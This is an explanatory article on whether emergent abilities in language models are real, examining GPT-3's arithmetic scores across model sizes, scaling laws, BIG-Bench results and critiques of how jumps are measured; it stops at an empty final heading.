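# Emergent abilities in language models: GPT-3's arithmetic and whether sudden capability jumps are real

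## What is meant by a sudden ability in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers usually build these models in families that share a design and training recipe but differ in size, and the larger models generally do better. Their average improvement at predicting text is so regular that developers can estimate it before they train the next size up. On some tasks, though, small and middle-sized models fail almost every time, and then a larger model of the same design gets most of the answers right. Researchers call such an ability emergent. They disagree about whether the models really improve suddenly or the tests only make it look that way.

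In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it had begun to learn translation, summarization and question answering from raw text, without training specific to those tasks. Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced its successor, GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They reported that the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, could do sums that the smaller versions mostly got wrong. In 2022 Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's overall performance can improve smoothly while specific abilities appear abruptly. A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022)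 and gave the definition that most later work cites. The main objection came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps were mainly a result of how researchers had scored the answers. The dispute is still open. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that more lenient scoring smooths out some of the jumps but not others.

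### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or several digits together. In GPT-3, a token averages about 0.7 of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a competent model puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris". To produce a longer passage, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

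Many tasks can be written as text for a language model to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is", for which a good continuation is the translation. Similarly, the right continuation after "48 plus 76 is" would be "124". A model that reliably gives the correct sums the highest probability can, for practical purposes, add.

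The parameters determine the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. Training compares the model's prediction at each position in a large amount of text with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody writes a rule for addition into the network, so if a model like GPT-3 can add, it has somehow learned to do so from predicting text.

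Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token of training text. Two of these (a multiplication and an addition) make the prediction, and about four compute the adjustments to the parameters. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the total is a little over 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. All eight models in the GPT-3 family trained on the same number of tokens, so a graph of their results looks much the same whether the horizontal axis shows parameters or compute.

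Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average over a large sample of text is the cross-entropy loss per token, which training reduces. Raising e to the power of minus this average gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model put on the right token.

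### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and looked for a pattern in the loss. Where neither the amount of data nor the length of training held a model back, they found that the loss L depended on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly and steadily. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Similar formulas held for the amount of data and for compute, some of them over more than six orders of magnitude. A power law makes a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend.

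Text is never wholly predictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and later versions of the scaling law add a constant for the loss that remains at any scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope differs between experimental regimes. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that it remains unclear why cross-entropy should follow a power law at all.

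### A smooth curve and a steep one

A model's loss on general text does not show which tasks it can do, so researchers test it on the tasks themselves. They tested GPT-3 mostly by few-shot prompting, which means putting solved examples in the prompt. For addition, the prompt contains several sums with their answers, followed by one without an answer, and the model continues the text. The model's parameters do not change, so the examples do not count as further training. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit. They deliberately left open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training text.

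OpenAI trained GPT-3 at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to test whether the power law relating loss to compute would continue to hold. It held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. But according to a summary by Ganguli and colleagues, accuracy on three-digit addition was below 1% for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter model.

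The formula above puts the loss at about 1.96 for 13 billion parameters and 1.60 for 175 billion, so the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 20%. These figures are rough, since the formula comes from smaller models and a different collection of text, but the order of magnitude is right. The gain is respectable, but it gives no reason to expect a tenfold rise in correct sums.

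Ganguli and colleagues compare the situation to the weather, where daily conditions are harder to predict than seasonal averages. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss changes slowly. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to the answer of a three-digit sum. If the loss on those tokens fell from 5 to zero, the average loss would fall by 0.000005, too little to notice on the overall curve. This explains how a task can improve suddenly while the overall curve stays smooth, but not why a particular task should do so at a particular model size. Ganguli and colleagues say they do not know when or why that happens. Not every task improves suddenly. For example, GPT-3's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose smoothly with model size.

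### The definition and its two halves

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They add that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For few-shot tasks, their criterion is that the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options and practically zero on sums, where the model has to write out the number itself.

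The definition leaves some room for judgement because it sets no score at which an ability counts as present. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters. In *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a plain-language account of the same work, Wei and Tay (2022) describe the curve for multi-digit addition as flat up to 13 billion parameters, with a jump after that. The 13-billion-parameter model gets 8% of its sums right, so both readings are defensible.

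The scale at which an ability emerges also depends on the model family and its training, so no single size applies to all language models. Wei and colleagues count 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, on which the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored near chance while a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM scored above chance. They suggest better training data and design differences as possible reasons.

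Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish two properties that the definition combines: sharpness and unpredictability. A rise is sharper when the score goes from near zero to high over a narrower range of scale. It is unpredictable when results from smaller models do not show where it will occur. A change can have either property without the other. Water freezes sharply, but at a known temperature. A score might rise gradually over a hundredfold increase in model size and still be hard to predict from the flat part of the curve.

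A sudden jump is harder to establish than a graph may suggest. The largest GPT-3 model has more than 13 times as many parameters as the second largest, so the published scores don't show whether performance jumps at one particular size or climbs steadily between the two.

The word "emergence" comes from older science. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) argued that large collections of particles have properties, and obey laws, that cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating from a few particles. In that tradition, emergence means that a new and simpler description becomes available, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of every molecule. The change need not be abrupt, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) stress in *Large Language Models and Emergence*.

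### Four separate questions

"GPT-3 suddenly learned to add" can be true in one sense and false in another. At least four questions hide in it:

- Does the score jump? This concerns only the graph. For a given test and a given scoring rule, either the score shoots up over a narrow range of sizes or it does not.
- Does the behaviour that the score grades jump? Many tests use exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the answer is 824, a model that writes 823 and a model that writes "banana" both get zero. Answers could improve steadily, digit by digit, while the score stood still.
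- Does the computation inside the network change abruptly? A network might go from imitating sums that resemble those in its training text to working out each digit and carrying the one. That switch could be quick or slow, and the answers alone may not show which.
- Could anyone have forecast the jump? The test here is a prediction made from smaller models before the larger one exists.

Evidence on one of these questions often settles little about the others. Wei and colleagues took six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden jumps and measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss was already improving at model sizes where the official scores were still close to random, but they could not use it to predict the size at which the scores would jump. A jump can therefore be unpredictable even when an underlying measure improves smoothly. They also thought that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete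 explanation, since they saw jumps on classification tasks too, where the model only has to choose among options.

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which success at a task comes together with new internal representations that condense the problem. They complain that most of the literature on language models uses it for any sudden improvement on a benchmark. Meeting their standard requires evidence from inside the network, which a plot of scores against size cannot provide, however steep the line. An ability that grew gradually would count as emergent if the network had developed a compact way of doing the task. A sharp jump presumably would not count if the larger model had merely memorised more sums.

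## What did GPT-3 do in arithmetic that smaller models could not?

Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests for GPT-3 to see how it handled tasks that require some calculation on the spot. Four tests covered addition of two numbers with two, three, four or five digits, and four covered subtraction with the same digit lengths. The last two covered multiplication of two-digit numbers and short expressions such as 6+(4*8). They generated 2,000 random problems for each test and ran all eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same problems.

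A typical problem reads "Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:", and the model should continue with 143. The few-shot version puts fifty solved problems in the same format before the question, the one-shot version puts one, and the zero-shot version puts none. Only the exact answer counts. The decoding program keeps the four most probable continuations at each step and returns the best of them, so a model scores only if the right number is more or less its top choice. A model that gives the right answer a 20% chance and a wrong one 30% will usually get no credit.

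The "two-digit" problems use numbers drawn with equal probability from 0 to 99, so some include single-digit numbers and are very easy. A program that always answered 99, the most common sum, would get 1% of the two-digit additions right. A program that could multiply only by 0 and 1 would get 4% of the multiplications right. Scores of a few per cent on these two tests are therefore weak evidence of arithmetic ability.

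### Scores by model size

The table gives the few-shot results for five of the ten tests, as the percentage of problems that each model solved.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Four-digit addition | Five-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.35 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.90 |
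| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.70 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.85 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 6.10 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 7.05 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.30 | 29.2 |

(The text of the paper gives 80.2% for three-digit addition where its tables give 80.4%, a difference of four problems.)

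The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, solved every two-digit addition problem and was the only one to solve more than a small fraction of the problems with four and five digits. It solved 186 of 2,000 five-digit additions, while the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved one. Subtraction showed a similar pattern. The largest model scored 98.9% with two-digit numbers, 94.2% with three, 26.8% with four and 9.9% with five, while the next largest scored 52.4%, 9.2%, 0.4% and zero. Chance cannot explain differences this large, since the standard error on a score of 9.3% over 2,000 problems is about 0.6 points.

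The scores do jump, at least on addition and subtraction. The multiplication score rises about fourfold between the two largest models, from a low base. Scores on the short expressions hardly jump, rising from 1.7% for the smallest model to 9.95% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 21.3% for the largest.

Brown and colleagues highlight the "significant jump" between their two largest models, which have 13 and 175 billion parameters. On two-digit addition, that thirteenfold increase in size adds about 44 points of accuracy. The previous step, from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, also adds 44 points, even though the model size does not quite double. The earlier step is therefore the better evidence for a sharp rise.

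### One example or fifty

The prompt also affects which increase in model size improves accuracy most. Without any solved examples, the 6.7-billion-parameter model gets 2.5% of two-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model 15.4% and the largest model 76.9%, so most of the improvement comes between the 13-billion-parameter model and the largest. With one solved example, the scores are 19.6%, 73.0% and 99.6%, and most of the improvement comes between the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models.

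The 13-billion-parameter model scores 15.4% with no examples in the prompt, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with fifty, although its parameters are the same each time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model also does worse with fifty examples than with one. Brown and colleagues remark that more examples are usually but not always better, and they suggest that adapting to the task, or at least recognising it, matters for getting these sums right. The test therefore partly measures whether the prompt gets a model to do what it can, so it is risky to conclude from one kind of prompt that a smaller model lacks an ability.

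Prompting does not explain the largest model's lead, however, because on nine of the ten tests it scored higher with no examples than any smaller model did with fifty. The exception was the test of short expressions, where it scored 9.75% and the best smaller model scored 9.95%. On three-digit addition, the largest model scored 34.2% with no examples, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with fifty, while no smaller model scored above 15.4% with any of the three prompts.

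### Was GPT-2 any worse?

A common summary is that arithmetic ability appeared between GPT-2 and GPT-3. This can refer to the two releases, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 of 2019 and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 of 2020, or to small and large models within the GPT-3 family, with "GPT-2" as shorthand for the small ones.

Arithmetic scores exist only for comparing GPT-3 models of different sizes. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and tested it on language tasks but not on arithmetic. Brown and colleagues wrote the arithmetic problems a year later and reported scores only for the eight GPT-3 models.

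The GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters is the natural stand-in for GPT-2, which is nearly the same size. It did as well as GPT-2 or better on two tests that both models were given without task-specific training. On CoQA, a reading-comprehension test graded by how much the answer overlaps with a reference answer, it scored 65.3 and GPT-2 scored 55. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 4.4% and GPT-2 scored about 4%. With fifty examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% of two-digit additions, 0.55% of three-digit additions and none of the longer ones. GPT-2 would probably have done about as badly, although general language scores are an imperfect guide to arithmetic.

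### What changed besides size

Brown and colleagues say that GPT-3 uses the same model and architecture as GPT-2 except for its attention, the operation by which the network draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. Every layer in GPT-2 can draw on all the earlier tokens in the window, while GPT-3 alternates such layers with ones that draw only on a band of nearby tokens. There is no obvious reason this would make a model better at arithmetic, and all eight GPT-3 models have it, including those that cannot add.

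The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, doubled from 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 to 2,048 in GPT-3. This probably made little difference to arithmetic, since fifty short sums take up about 700 tokens and would also have fit in GPT-2's window.

The training text changed much more. GPT-2 learned from about 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and filtered it down to 570 gigabytes. The filtered text made up 60% of the training mix. A larger collection of linked pages supplied another 22%, and two sets of books and the English Wikipedia supplied most of the rest. If the new text contained more worked arithmetic, GPT-3 had an advantage over GPT-2 unrelated to model size.

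Results from outside OpenAI suggest that this is a serious possibility. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports zero-shot scores on the same kinds of problem for two openly released models trained on different text from GPT-3. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, solved 23.8% of two-digit additions, while the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved 2.5%. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, solved 57.0%. It also outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two-digit subtraction, 68.0% to 58.0%. A model's size alone evidently does not determine whether it can add, though training text may not be the whole explanation, since the models' designs and tokenizers also differ.

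The fairest comparison is within the GPT-3 family, because every model trained on the same mix of data and the same 300 billion tokens. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, training the largest model took about 135 times as much compute as training the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Nobody added a calculator, a module for numbers or special training in arithmetic, so in that sense the claim of "no architectural change" is true.

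The larger GPT-3 models differed from the smaller ones in several ways. Between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters, the number of layers rose from 24 to 96 and the width of each layer from 2,048 units to 12,288. OpenAI also trained the larger models with bigger batches and lower learning rates, as is usual. Depth may matter for sums, because a network with more layers can perform more steps in sequence before it produces a token. The few-shot scores on two-digit addition are consistent with this idea. The three models from 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters all have 24 layers and score around 4%. The two with 32 layers score 8.9% and 11.9%, and the one with 40 layers scores 55.5%. But nearly everything grows together across the eight models, so their scores can't show whether depth or some other difference helps the larger ones add.

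### Small networks can learn to add

Muffo, Cocco and Bertino (2023), in *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition*, tested GPT-3's arithmetic problems on GPT-2 Small, which has about 117 million parameters, rather than on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They first fine-tuned the model, meaning they continued its training on examples of the task. For addition, they used 12,000 sums that were not in the test and tried three ways of writing them.

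The plain version gave the two numbers and the result. A spaced version also wrote the sum with spaces between the digits, so 868 became 8 6 8. In the third version, the model named the place of each digit (8 units, 6 tens, 8 hundreds), added units to units and tens to tens, and then put the number back together. The percentages of additions solved were as follows.

| Model and method | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
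|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned, plain | 53.35 | 5.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned, spaced | 90.10 | 77.75 | 67.10 | 57.95 |
| GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned, places named | 99.75 | 81.95 | 80.05 | 72.85 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, fifty examples | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.3 |

When the digits were spelled out, a network about 1/1,500 the size of GPT-3 easily beat it on four- and five-digit sums. So neither GPT-2's basic design nor a small number of parameters prevented addition. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) also found that GPT-2-type networks add well after direct training, provided they receive each digit separately.

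The plain version shows how much the format matters. After training on 12,000 sums written with ordinary numbers, GPT-2 Small scored 5.6% on three-digit addition, below the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no special training. A likely reason is that a single token in GPT-2 or GPT-3 may hold several digits, which obscures the columns of a sum. In the spaced version, each digit is its own token.

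Muffo and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-3, with four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. It solved 3% of the two-digit additions and none of the longer ones. They suspect that the long prompt distracted the model from the sum. Their test was less precise than the original because it used only the first 100 problems of each set and chose tokens with some randomness, but these differences are far too small to explain a drop from 100% to 3%.

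Neural networks had done addition before GPT-3. GPT-3 was new because it learned addition as a by-product of predicting general text, and could add when given only a few examples in the prompt, or none. The smaller models in the family were trained on the same text but mostly did not learn to add.

### Did it just memorise the sums?

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the web contains many sums, so the model might have memorised some answers. To check, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit test problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus" (and the equivalent for subtraction). They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Even if GPT-3 had memorised all 17 additions, they would account for less than one percentage point of its 80% accuracy on addition.

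The search would miss a sum in a table, in a column of figures on a bill, or in a sentence such as "350 calories at breakfast, 200 from the cereal and 150 from the milk", so the true share of problems that the model had seen in some form is surely higher than 0.85%. But there are a million ordered pairs of three-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros), and to score 80% by recall the model would have had to see most of them, in one order or the other. There are 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and it is not credible that the model scored 9.3% on these by recall alone, because it would have had to memorise hundreds of millions of sums.

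Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible pairs, or about 5,000 if the order doesn't matter. The web may well contain all of them many times over, and the paper reports no search for them. Taken alone, GPT-3's perfect score on these problems is consistent with memorising the answers.

Brown and colleagues also note that when the model got a sum wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which suggests to them that it was trying to do the calculation and not looking up the answer. Some early readers of the paper objected that this error fits memorisation just as well. There are only 100 sums of two single digits, and a model that had memorised them and simply applied them column by column would drop every carry. Given 556 plus 497, it would write 943 instead of 1,053.

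The largest GPT-3 model's scores show that it could carry on short sums, usually correctly. A model that added each column correctly and wrote out the leftmost column in full, but never carried, would get a two-digit sum right only when the units added up to 9 or less, which happens for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Each extra digit adds another column that must not produce a carry, so this model's expected scores would be 55% for two digits, 30% for three (0.55²), 17% for four and 9% for five. GPT-3 scored 100%, 80.4%, 25.5% and 9.3%. On three-digit sums, at least 50 of its 80 percentage points must have come from problems with a carry. Its five-digit score is about the same as that of the model that never carries, so it doesn't show that GPT-3 could carry on sums of that length.

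It is probably a coincidence that the 13-billion-parameter model's 55.5% on two-digit addition is almost exactly what a model that never carries would get. The same model scored 73% with one example, which is too high for a model that never carries, and 8.4% on three-digit addition, which is much too low.

Neither recalling whole sums nor recalling the sum of each column without carrying explains GPT-3's three-digit results. But the model did not necessarily use the method children learn at school. It might have memorized many two-digit sums and combined them, or estimated the size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately. Muffo and colleagues take the collapse in accuracy at five digits as a sign that GPT-3 had not learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length. Brown and colleagues conclude from the same scores that it had "at least some capacity to generalize to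 larger numbers of digits". Both descriptions are fair. Saying more would require looking inside a network, which neither group did with GPT-3.

### Eight models, trained once each

The seven smaller GPT-3 models are fairly evenly spaced in size, each between 1.7 and 2.8 times as large as the one before. At that spacing, there would have been about three more models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, at roughly 26, 52 and 104 billion. Nobody knows what they would have scored. GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters, but its score can't substitute for a missing GPT-3 score because it comes from a different model family.

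There is also only one model of each size. Training starts from random parameter values, so a second run at the same size would have produced a slightly different network, and it is unknown how much the arithmetic scores would have changed. OpenAI did not repeat the largest run even though a bug had left some test questions from other benchmarks in the training text. Brown and colleagues wrote that the cost made retraining "not feasible".

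Some published scores suggest that individual models can be erratic. Without examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter model solved only one of the 2,000 short expressions, while the models with 350 and 760 million parameters solved 59 and 55. Low scores on this test are hard to interpret, and the drop disappears once the prompt contains an example, so it may be a matter of answer format. The jump in two-digit addition between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters is much larger. It appears with one example and with fifty, and in subtraction too, but it is still a difference between two training runs.

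## How common were such jumps on other tasks?

GPT-3's arithmetic was one skill in one model family, whereas BIG-Bench covered many skills and several kinds of model. In 2020, researchers at Google began asking colleagues elsewhere for tasks that they expected to be too hard for language models. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author took part, 450 people from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks. The organisers ran the tasks on models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, including OpenAI's GPT models and two kinds of transformer network.

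Scores rose smoothly with model size on some tasks and did not rise at all on others. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) reports that about 5% of the tasks, or roughly ten, showed what the organisers called breakthroughs, which were rapid, dramatic jumps at some size. Examples include unscrambling the letters of a word, reading the International Phonetic Alphabet and finding an English equivalent for a Swahili proverb. Scores on tasks that depended mainly on knowledge or memory tended to improve gradually. Breakthroughs were typical of tasks with several steps and of tasks with what *Artificial Scientific Discovery* calls "brittle metrics", scoring rules that give no credit to an answer with a small flaw.

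The organisers also noticed that the form of the question affected how suddenly accuracy rose with model size. In one task, models had to name a film from a row of emojis. Small models produced nonsense, middle-sized ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the largest correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. When the organisers offered a choice of answers instead, accuracy rose more gradually.

### The catalogue of Wei and colleagues

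Wei and colleagues gathered results from BIG-Bench and from the papers that had introduced the large models of the time, including GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. For each ability, they listed the smallest model that showed it and the compute used to train that model. Some of the entries follow.

| Task or method | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
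|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
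| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The first and fourth entries are methods. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A scratchpad is similar, except that researchers fine-tune the model to write the steps. Wei and colleagues counted a method as emergent if it helped only models above some size and either had no effect on smaller ones or made them worse.

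The largest compute figure in the table is about 28,000 times the smallest. The compute needed to beat chance also differed between model families on the same task. On BIG-Bench's "modified arithmetic", which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs and LaMDA at about 10²³.

Researchers also soon lowered some thresholds. In early experiments, fine-tuning a model to follow written instructions worsened models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group then got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. GPT-3 had also failed at the Word in Context task, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. But more scale was enough for PaLM, which kept the same general design and succeeded at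 540 billion parameters after failing at 62 billion.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They judged 67 to be emergent and 58 to improve smoothly. On another 45, no model did better than chance. The remaining 40 fit none of these categories, in some cases because the scores were noisy or fell as models got larger.

By this count, 32% of the tasks were emergent, compared with the 5% that showed breakthroughs. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, since no model before PaLM could do 42 of the 67 emergent tasks. Excluding those leaves 25 tasks, or 12% of the total. Wei and colleagues also used a looser criterion, which did not require a dramatic rise above chance. The criterion leaves room for judgement, so two of the authors worked together and agreed on every task they labelled emergent.

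They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. The share was highest for tasks tagged with analogical reasoning, word senses, truthfulness, social reasoning or emotional understanding. To their surprise, it was fairly low for arithmetic and mathematics. Arithmetic tasks appear in all four of their groups. "Modified arithmetic" is emergent, performance on five versions of "simple arithmetic" improves smoothly, "multistep arithmetic" is flat, and a task called "arithmetic" is among the leftovers because it emerged at only 1 billion parameters. Whether a model family shows a jump in arithmetic depends on which sums the test contains and how it presents them.

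### Where the number 137 comes from

The often-cited figure of 137 emergent abilities in language models comes from a blog post, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, by the 2022 paper's first author, Wei. He added up 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 tasks from individual papers and 12 methods of prompting or training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* refers readers to the 2022 paper's appendix for the list, rather than to the blog post.

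Some of the 137 abilities overlap. High-school biology and college biology count as two, and three-digit addition appears once from the GPT-3 paper and again as part of modified arithmetic. For 44 of the 51 MMLU subjects on the list, the first model to succeed was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The next smaller Chinchilla has 7 billion parameters, so almost a third of the list comes from a single tenfold gap in model size.

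The BIG-Bench entries have a similar weakness. In 48 of the 67 cases, the model that Wei credits with the ability is the largest in its family, so the evidence for a rise within that family comes from one model. On three other tasks, the first model to succeed was the smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, so there is no smaller PaLM to compare it with. It also used only about an eighth as much training compute as the largest GPT-3. Those three tasks show that PaLM differed from earlier families, perhaps in its training data, but they are not evidence of a jump with size.

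In a later post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei responded to the complaint that too few model sizes had been tested. He accepted that accuracy might look smooth with enough models of intermediate size, but argued that scores would still be flat below some size and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. This is a fair defence of the claim that the rises were unpredictable, but Wei in effect concedes that the published curves cannot show how sharp they were.

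### A formula for jumps

The BIG-Bench organisers also measured jumps with formulas. As Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, explain, "linearity" measures how reliably performance improves with scale, and "breakthroughness" how far a model learns a task only above a critical size. Schaeffer and colleagues later used a BIG-Bench formula under the name "emergence score" when they re-examined the benchmark by scoring rule. With the models in order of size, it is

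emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step)

where a step is the difference between the results of two neighbouring models. The sign is positive if the model with the highest result is larger than the one with the lowest, and negative otherwise. The idea is to compare the whole rise with a typical step. If most steps are tiny and one is huge, the score is high.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives an example in which four models of increasing size get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the squares of these steps are 25, 100 and 4,900. The median square is 100, and its square root is 10. The emergence score is the full range of 85 points divided by 10, which is 8.5. Four models improving in equal steps would have an emergence score of 3.

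According to the same survey, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if it scored above 100. The survey describes this threshold as too strict and suggests that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. In GPT-3's few-shot results, two-digit addition scores about 33, so it would count only under the lower threshold. Three-digit addition scores 321 and four-digit addition 510, so both count under either threshold. Five-digit addition has no score because most of its steps are zero, which makes the formula divide by zero.

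Two-digit addition scores lowest, even though it has the best evidence of a sharp rise, because the small models were already improving a little. The four-digit score is high because the median step there is 0.05 percentage points, which is one problem out of 2,000. If it had been two problems, the score would have halved. The emergence score therefore depends heavily on tiny differences between models that nearly always fail.

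The formula works worst when there are few model sizes. With three, as in PaLM, there are only two steps, and the median of the squared steps is their average. If the first step is zero and the second contains the whole rise, the score is √2, or about 1.4. If the steps are equal, the score is 2, the highest possible. So steady improvement scores higher than a perfect jump, and no PaLM result could come close to a cut-off of 20 or 100. Steady improvement across the 13 LaMDA models would score 12, more than the sudden rise in the four-model example. Scores from families with different numbers of models are therefore not comparable.

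The formula also ignores the distance between model sizes, so it treats the step from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters the same as the step from 13 to 175 billion. Leaving out intermediate models can therefore make a gradual climb look like a jump. Sorting tasks by eye has the same problem. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) assembled an "emergent suite" of BIG-Bench tasks mainly by looking for ones on which PaLM was roughly flat at 8 and 62 billion parameters and then improved suddenly at 540 billion. Each of the two larger models is about eight times the size of the one before it, so performance may have climbed gradually at sizes in between, as it may have between the two largest GPT-3 models.

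With so many combinations of tasks, scoring rules and models to search, some apparent jumps could also be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (they say about a million), and a few would probably look like jumps even if none were real. Small tests make false jumps more likely. One task that Wei and colleagues examined closely had only 32 questions, so scores in the middle of the range have a standard error of about 8 or 9 percentage points.

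Chance doesn't explain the jump in arithmetic well, though, because both GPT-3 and LaMDA show it. Ye and colleagues found further signs of regularity by training a small neural network to fill in missing BIG-Bench results from 56,143 records. Its predictions explained 94% of the variance on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent and 95% on the others, and modified arithmetic was among the most predictable tasks. They suggest that the network learned the jump from results for other model families, or from tests with a different number of examples in the prompt. Predicting a jump from smaller models alone is much harder.

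Later benchmarks have data on many more models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a 2025 analysis in which Sun and Wang studied two collections, one of 1,186 models and one of 4,569. They found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, only gradual and sometimes uneven curves. But pooling models from many families could hide real jumps if each family's jump came at a different model size.

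### Did partial credit remove the jumps?

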